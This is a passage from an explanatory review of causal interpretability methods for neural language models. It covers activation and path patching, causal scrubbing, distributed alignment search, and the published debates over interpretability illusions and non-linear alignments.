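These results refute tracing as a guide to where to edit, but not as a measure of which states carry information about the answer. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain why a layer's state can carry information that the layer does not store. A clean state from one layer already includes the work of every earlier layer, so restoring it can bring back the answer even if the crucial computation happened earlier. An edit can presumably override a fact by adding a strong enough signal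 anywhere that later layers will read it. Editing guided by localisation is still a research topic, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) include it among the safety applications of mechanistic interpretability in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

### Path patching

Causal tracing scores one location at a time. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the components of GPT-2 small work together to complete prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary", a task they call indirect object identification. They measured the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names before it converts them into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as likely as "John".

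Ordinary patching changes a head's output for every later component. Path patching changes it for one chosen receiver:

1. Run the model on the original sentence, and on a copy with three unrelated names, which removes the clue that one name occurs twice.
2. Run the original sentence again, but give the receiver the head's output from the copy. The change may travel directly or through MLPs, but not through other heads.
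3. Recompute everything after the receiver, and record how far the logit difference falls.

Wang and colleagues describe this as a generalisation of Vig and colleagues' mediation analysis. It separates a head's direct influence on the receiver from influence that passes through other heads.

The researchers worked backwards from the output. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 pushed it most strongly towards the right name. These "name movers" attend mainly to "Mary" and copy whatever name they attend to. Taking the name movers as receivers, the researchers found that four heads in layers 7 and 8 steer them away from "John". Those four depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition. The complete circuit, meaning the set of components responsible for the behaviour, has 26 heads. When the researchers replaced all other heads' outputs with averages, the logit difference was 87% of its original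 value.

The circuit did less well on other tests. Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over their role. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They then searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. The largest gap they found was 3.09, almost as large as the whole effect, so the circuit was still missing something important.

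The circuit helped predict an error. Since GPT-2 small relies on detecting the repeated name, also repeating "Mary", the correct answer, should cause errors. With this change, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, while an extra mention of "John" caused no increase. Wang and colleagues concede that one could have found these examples without the circuit.

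Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the search with ACDC, which works backwards through the network, patching one connection at a time and removing those with little effect.

### Causal scrubbing

A circuit diagram usually comes with claims about what each part computes. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from Redwood Research, the AI safety group where most of Wang's team worked, describes a way to test all these claims at once. The researcher writes the explanation as a graph and matches its nodes to parts of the network. The graph then determines which activations should be interchangeable.

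Suppose a network receives three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is above 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part C is irrelevant. If the input is (5, 6, 7), A's activation can be replaced with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. C's activation can be replaced with its activation on any input. The algorithm works back from the output, draws the replacement inputs at random, and makes every permitted replacement together. It then measures how much of the network's performance remains. If the hypothesis is right, performance should not change.

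Redwood Research prefers to replace activations with those from other inputs rather than with zeros or averages, which later layers may never normally receive. Using an activation from a random input preserves the usual statistical properties and removes only the connection to the current input.

The researchers tested a claim about which heads matter in a small transformer that judges whether parentheses balance, together with two more detailed claims about how those heads work. With one detailed claim added, the scrubbed model kept 88% or 84% of its performance, depending on the claim, and with both it kept 72%. They also studied induction heads, which continue repeated text by predicting B after "A B … A". The simple account of these heads recovered 35% of performance, and a more complicated one recovered 86%.

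A high score does not guarantee a correct explanation. If two features always occur together in the data, scrubbing cannot show which one a component detects. An explanation can also score higher than it should if it leaves out components that work against the behaviour, such as the heads in Wang's circuit that lower the model's score for the right name.

Opinions differ on what the low scores mean. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote both the scrubbing post and the circuit paper, later wrote in a review that the main contribution was negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability within months. He thinks others avoided the method partly because "it makes your explanations look bad". Another commenter replied that researchers had used it on very small models with decent success. A co-author of the post also admitted not knowing how to interpret a score of 20% or 50%. This is a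 real weakness, because readers can't tell from a single percentage whether an explanation is missing a minor detail or the main mechanism.

### One operation with several names

The line of influence between these works is fairly clear. Meng and colleagues cite both Pearl and the work of Vig and colleagues for their method. Wang and colleagues also build on Vig, the causal scrubbing post describes Wang's project as a strong inspiration, and an author of ACDC has said that scrubbing inspired it. In *Attribution Patching*, Neel Nanda recalls a similar history. The gender bias study was the earliest example he had seen, but he first met the technique in the ROME paper, and he is not sure where the names "activation patching" and "causal tracing" came from.

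The Stanford work on causal abstraction developed in parallel. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* traces the method to the group's 2020 study of negation and to Beckers and Halpern's theory. Researchers in the two areas knew of each other's work, since Wang and colleagues cite the 2021 abstraction paper as an example of mechanistic interpretability. When a reader pointed out that scrubbing resembled the Stanford method, one of the scrubbing authors called it "a pretty different algorithm" for a related problem. The main difference is that scrubbing makes only replacements that should leave behaviour unchanged, while interchange interventions also include swaps that should change the output to a particular answer. The journal version of *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2025) describes patching, tracing, scrubbing and mediation analysis in one formal language.

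Heimersheim and Nanda list five names for the general technique: activation patching, interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis. They advise against the term "causal tracing" because some researchers use it only for the version with noise, and others use it for any method that restores clean states.

### Restoring and corrupting

Which run a method alters matters more than what the method is called. Meng and colleagues put clean states into a corrupted run, and Wang and colleagues did the reverse.

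| Variant | Run that the researcher alters | Replacement state | What the researcher looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring ("denoising") | Corrupted | From the clean run | States that suffice to bring the answer back |
| Corrupting ("noising", resample ablation) | Clean | From the corrupted run | States that the answer depends on |
| Mean ablation | Clean | Average over a dataset | States that the answer depends on |
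| Zero ablation | Clean | Zeros | States that the answer depends on |

Heimersheim and Nanda show with a small example that restoring and corrupting components can give opposite results. Suppose component C produces the answer only if A and B both work. Restoring A alone does nothing, since B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks the answer. Now suppose C needs only one of them. Restoring either is enough, while corrupting one does nothing because the other still works. The backup heads in GPT-2 small behave much like the second case, which is why removing the name movers did so little damage. A researcher who only restores components, or only corrupts them, can therefore miss some that matter.

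### Noise, words and measures

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much results depend on such choices. They first compared two ways of corrupting the prompt, adding noise and replacing the subject with a similar one, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak for MLPs around layer 16, while the peak was barely visible with word replacement. Across settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with word replacement.

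Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways that no real sentence would. Their evidence comes from Wang et al.'s indirect object identification task, where the name mover heads give 58% of their attention to the right name on clean sentences. Noise left their attention split between the two names, at 26% and 21%, whereas word replacement switched the names' roles. Restoring the four heads that direct the name movers' attention recovered the whole logit difference after word replacement, but only about half of it after noise. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, word replacement gave a sharper peak than noise.

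The choice of measure also affects the results. With word replacement, the summed effect at the subject's last token was 4.3 times that at its middle tokens when Zhang and Nanda measured probability, but only 1.2 times when they measured logit difference. Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. In their experiment on Wang's task, the corrupted model gave the original name an average probability of 3%, so restoring a harmful head could lower that average by at most three percentage points. They therefore missed one of the two known harmful heads.

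The last choice was the size of the window, or how many layers to restore at once. Restoring several MLP layers together produced peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of their separate effects, and restoring single layers produced only a weak peak. Nanda guesses that Meng and colleagues needed windows of ten layers because they measured probability, which can make a substantial change in the logits look negligible.

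Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting prompts by replacing words where possible instead of adding noise, measuring logit difference instead of probability, and patching single layers before trying windows of several layers. Meng and colleagues had used noise, probability and wide windows, all of which made facts look more concentrated in the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. Zhang and Nanda do not call the earlier results illusory, but the evidence for that location is weaker than the original peaks suggest, even setting aside what Hase and colleagues found about editing.

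### Patching by 2026

Cost limited how finely researchers could patch. Testing every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes about 120,000 runs of GPT-2 XL. Nanda's attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass, using the approximation

effect ≈ (clean state − corrupted state) · gradient of the measure

Nanda estimates that attribution patching takes about 30,000 times less compute than activation patching. It works well for small pieces, such as the output of one head, and badly for whole hidden states, where the change is too large for a linear approximation. Nanda recommends using it to find candidates to check with activation patching. Later methods apply the same approximation to the connections between components.

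Researchers have also patched units smaller than heads and layers. Some replace only certain directions within a hidden state, but *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for? (2023)* shows that this can create an illusion of its own. Others build a substitute model in which more interpretable features replace the MLPs, then trace a circuit through those features for a single prompt. Because the substitute only approximates the original, the circuit may cover just part of the real mechanism.

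Barez and colleagues describe activation patching as a simple way to get direct causal evidence, but say that it needs many runs and that whole components can be too coarse a unit. They recommend interchange interventions and causal scrubbing for checking a circuit after it has been found. They say that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour and are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. They also criticise the field for reporting hand-picked examples and omitting simple baselines. Their proposed checks include repeating an analysis on paraphrased prompts and comparing a circuit with random sets of components of the same size.

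## Distributed alignment search and the dispute over what it shows, 2023 to 2026

In early 2023, researchers still tested a network against an algorithm by trying one candidate location at a time. A hidden state in BERT has 768 entries, so there were far too many groups of neurons that might hold a variable to check them all. Researchers also assumed that each variable had its own neurons, although a single neuron often contributes to several concepts. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) addressed both problems with distributed alignment search (DAS). Researchers using DAS look for a variable along directions in a hidden state instead of in particular neurons, and they find these directions by gradient descent.

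### A network with a rotated hidden layer

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with another network that computes AND, coding True as 1 and False as 0. Its hidden layer holds the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

- neuron 1 = 0.94 × first input − 0.34 × second input
- neuron 2 = 0.34 × first input + 0.94 × second input
- output = True if neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 1.8 is above zero

The network answers correctly on all four inputs. If (0, 1) is the base and (1, 1) is the source, swapping the variable that holds the first input gives the algorithm two True values, so it returns True. In the network, neuron 1 takes its source value of 0.60 and neuron 2 keeps its base value of 0.94. The result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, or False.

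Suppose the researcher first rotates both hidden states back by 20 degrees. The base state becomes (0, 1) and the source state (1, 1), so swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 1). Rotating forward again gives neuron values of 0.60 and 1.28, and the result is 0.08, or True. Every swap of this kind succeeds because each coordinate of the rotated state is one of the inputs.

Two of the 32 possible single-neuron swaps fail, which gives an IIA of 93.75%. A researcher who considered only individual neurons would conclude that the network follows the algorithm approximately, when it follows it exactly.

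### Learning the rotation

In a trained network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. DAS represents it as an orthogonal matrix R, which preserves lengths and angles and can be undone by its transpose Rᵀ. If P picks out the k rotated coordinates assigned to a variable, and h_b and h_s are the hidden states on the base and the source, the swap produces

h_new = Rᵀ[(I − P)R h_b + P R h_s]

The network continues its computation from h_new, and the algorithm determines the answer the network should now give. The loss is the cross-entropy between the network's output and that answer, so it is high when the network gives the answer a low probability. Gradient descent then adjusts R to reduce the loss.

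DAS keeps the network's weights and the algorithm frozen and changes only how the hidden state is divided up. Researchers still have to choose the layer, the position and k. IIT uses the same kind of loss to change the network until it fits the algorithm.

### Equality and entailment

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small three-layer network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, (w = x) = (y = z). The answer is True for (A, A, B, B) and for (A, B, C, D), but False for (A, B, C, C). They compared three algorithms that all solve the task, measuring the IIA of each in the network's first layer.

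| What the algorithm stores | DAS | Nearest neuron-based alignment | Brute-force search over neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Left equality only | 99% | 60% | 64% |
| Identity of the first object | 52% | 46% | 50% |

These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to learn the rotation, so they are somewhat generous. In the third layer, IIA for both equalities was at most 53%.

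The researchers then learned a second rotation within the directions for left equality to test whether those directions actually held the identities of the objects. IIA stayed at about 50%, which is chance, so the network seems to store the equality relation itself.

The result was different for BERT on the 2020 negation task. At layer 9, IIA reached 100% for an algorithm with one variable for negation and another for the relation between the two words that differ. But the directions for the relation could be split into one set for each word, with an IIA of up to 98%. BERT may therefore store words such as "taxi" and "car" separately and compare them later, instead of storing their relation. Swapping in another pair of words changes the relation just as reliably as swapping a stored relation would, so even a perfect IIA does not show which of the two BERT stores.

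### Price brackets in Alpaca

Choosing k by trial and error takes a lot of compute in larger models. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns k along with the rotation. During training, each rotated coordinate can be partly swapped, with a weight between 0 and 1. The method learns where the boundary between swapped and unswapped coordinates lies, and this boundary gradually sharpens until every weight is 0 or 1.

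They applied the method to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters that follows instructions. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if something costs between, for example, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave an amount. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms:

| What the algorithm stores | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
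| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint of the range | 70% | about 60% |
| The range itself | 72% | about 60% |

The difference is clearer against the random baseline. The algorithms that check limits beat it by 36 to 40 percentage points, and the others by only 10 to 12.

The results also carried over to new prompts. A rotation learned for the range from 5.49 to 8.49 worked equally well for 2.51 to 5.51 dollars. IIA for the two-limit algorithm fell only to 83% when the researchers put irrelevant text before the instruction, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no".

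These extra robustness tests turned out to be essential, because without them a result on a model with random weights might have looked like a partial success. On a copy of LLaMA (the model underlying Alpaca) with random weights, Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 69%, about what always giving the most common answer would score. The researchers could even find directions that made this model answer "dog" and "give". But its IIA fell to zero on every robustness test.

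### Dormant pathways

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda raise a different objection. They argue that swapping activations along a direction can change the output in the expected way even if the network never uses that direction to carry the variable.

Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden neurons hold (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 × neuron 1 + 2 × neuron 2 + 1 × neuron 3. Only neuron 3 carries x to the output. Neuron 1 also varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Neuron 2 could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always zero.

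Swapping along the direction halfway between neurons 1 and 2, with x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping neuron 3 would give the same output. Here, the difference in neuron 1 between the two inputs activates neuron 2, which opens a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

This can easily happen in transformer MLPs. In GPT-2 small, the MLP expands each state to 3,072 numbers and then compresses it to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the expanded state have no effect on the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a single direction that encodes which of the two names comes first in Wang and colleagues' indirect object identification task. They searched an MLP that the earlier circuit study had found unimportant, and the hidden state after the same layer. The table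 shows how much each swap reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name, which is the swap's intended effect.

| What the researchers swapped | Layer-8 MLP | Hidden state after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found with DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
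| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on the disconnected part, and swapping the whole activation does slightly the opposite of what was intended. In the hidden state, all three swaps work. No direction there is disconnected from everything downstream, so the researchers instead removed the part that the three name mover heads do not read. They recommend using DAS on whole hidden states, which all information at a position must pass through, and checking any direction by other means.

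The same mechanism may explain why ROME can edit facts in layers that seem not to store them. Makelov and colleagues show that, in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction in the MLP. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention lost almost all its effect. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway, which fits what Hase and colleagues found.

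### The reply

The five researchers who wrote the DAS paper and two colleagues responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They first object that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. In the copying network, removing the disconnected part of neuron 3's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that swapping along this remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 rather than 5.

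Their calculation leaves the remainder shorter than a unit vector. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length one, and when the remainder is rescaled to that length, it moves the output to 5. But the same is true of the supposedly illusory direction, since only one direction in the hidden layer affects the output. The test therefore cannot single out neuron 3 in this example, with or without rescaling. The GPT-2 experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because an MLP in GPT-2 has 768 outputs.

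Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP swap changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. They add that a large percentage fall in the logit difference can be trivial, for instance if a probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. The fall here was more substantial. On a typical prompt, a 46.7% fall takes the odds on the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had argued that three components with effects of this size would be enough to flip the answer.

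The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues used new names and sentence templates for testing in their experiment on names, but in the experiment on facts they learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return the other fact's answer, and would probably not work for a third fact.

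The deeper disagreement is about what an explanation is for. Wu and colleagues see these directions as real features of the network, and consider it normal for hidden states to vary in ways that later layers ignore. Makelov and colleagues concede that in the copying network the labels "faithful" and "illusory" depend on the choice of coordinates. But in GPT-2 they found even stronger directions of this kind after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect cannot be evidence of anything the MLP learned. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, suggest that the dispute disappears once each side states its goal. A direction that reliably controls the output is useful for steering the model but may mislead someone who wants to know how the model normally works.

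In practice the two sides differ little. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on names and also found that IIA was high in the hidden state after layer 8 (70%) and low in the MLP (4%). Atticus Geiger, a lead author of the DAS paper and a co-author of the reply, is also listed as an author on the 2024 conference version of the paper that the reply criticises.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

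Geiger and colleagues had already tested DAS on networks with random weights in their original paper. On the equality task, IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. They took this as confirmation that DAS "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure". However, the results from the wide networks suggest that DAS can find structure that fits by chance when there is enough random structure to search.

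Denis Sutter and colleagues examined what happens if the map can be non-linear as well. The theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* shows that an alignment with perfect IIA then exists for any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different hidden states.
- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it.
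- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second condition means that a hidden state always identifies the input. A sufficiently flexible map can then carry out the algorithm itself, regardless of what the network computes, by computing the algorithm's variables from the state and turning any swapped combination of them into a state that produces the required output.

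Sutter and colleagues used a small reversible neural network as the map. With linear maps, the equality variables were easy to find in the first layer and hard to find in the third, as in the original study. With non-linear maps, this difference disappeared. On the indirect object identification task, IIA reached 100% for language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

The theorem does not apply when the map is restricted to rotations, but this restriction assumes that networks encode variables linearly. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, as several recent studies report, DAS can miss it. Allowing non-linear maps would recover the variable but make success almost meaningless, a difficulty that probing also had.

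Some evidence favours linear maps. As a Pythia model with 410 million parameters learned the task, IIA with a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while IIA with the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot turn it into a formal argument. But IIA with a linear map sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so linear maps too may partly learn the task.

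Testing on new cases offers a more practical safeguard. The theorem does not establish whether a map learned on some inputs will work on others. The non-linear maps failed when the test sentences used names absent from training, and the random LLaMA model failed in the same way. Researchers must still judge how different the new cases should be, because the non-linear maps did work on new sentences with familiar names. The checks that Barez and colleagues proposed for circuits in 2026 follow the same reasoning.

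The theorem also limits what a general theory can settle. *Causal Abstraction*, which Geiger and others began in 2023 and published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025, provides a common formal language for stating exactly how mediation analysis, tracing, patching and scrubbing differ, for instance in which states they replace and what they compare afterwards. It also gives IIA a precise meaning, as a measure of how closely an algorithm approximates a network under a given alignment. But it does not make the results of one method evidence for those of another, and it cannot determine which alignments are reasonable. Nor does expressing causal tracing with noise in this language remove the weaknesses that Zhang and Nanda found in it.

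### Rival explanations and unfamiliar states

Even without non-linear maps, more than one explanation can get a perfect score. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They tested two algorithms against every possible group of neurons and found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. They also counted perfect alignments across many algorithms, and the median per network rose from 8 with two neurons per layer to 3,700 with five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment.

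These networks are tiny, and training them on several tasks at once reduced the number of alternatives. The researchers also did not learn any rotations. But groups of neurons are a special case of what DAS can find, so learning rotations does not obviously prevent the same problem. The Alpaca result supports limit checks over the two alternatives that Wu and colleagues tried, but other algorithms might fit equally well.

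Swaps can also put a network into states that it never reaches by itself, as in the copying network, where neuron 2 is always zero without a swap. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose a network's normal states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Enough swaps will produce states outside nearly any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates.

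Grant and colleagues measured such shifts with several common methods, including Boundless DAS on Alpaca. They consider a shift harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and harmful if it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour in ways that the experiment doesn't test. To reduce the risk of harmful shifts, they added a term to the DAS loss that penalises unusual states. On Alpaca, this brought the swapped states closer to normal ones without lowering accuracy, which is some evidence that the original result did not depend on how unusual those states were.
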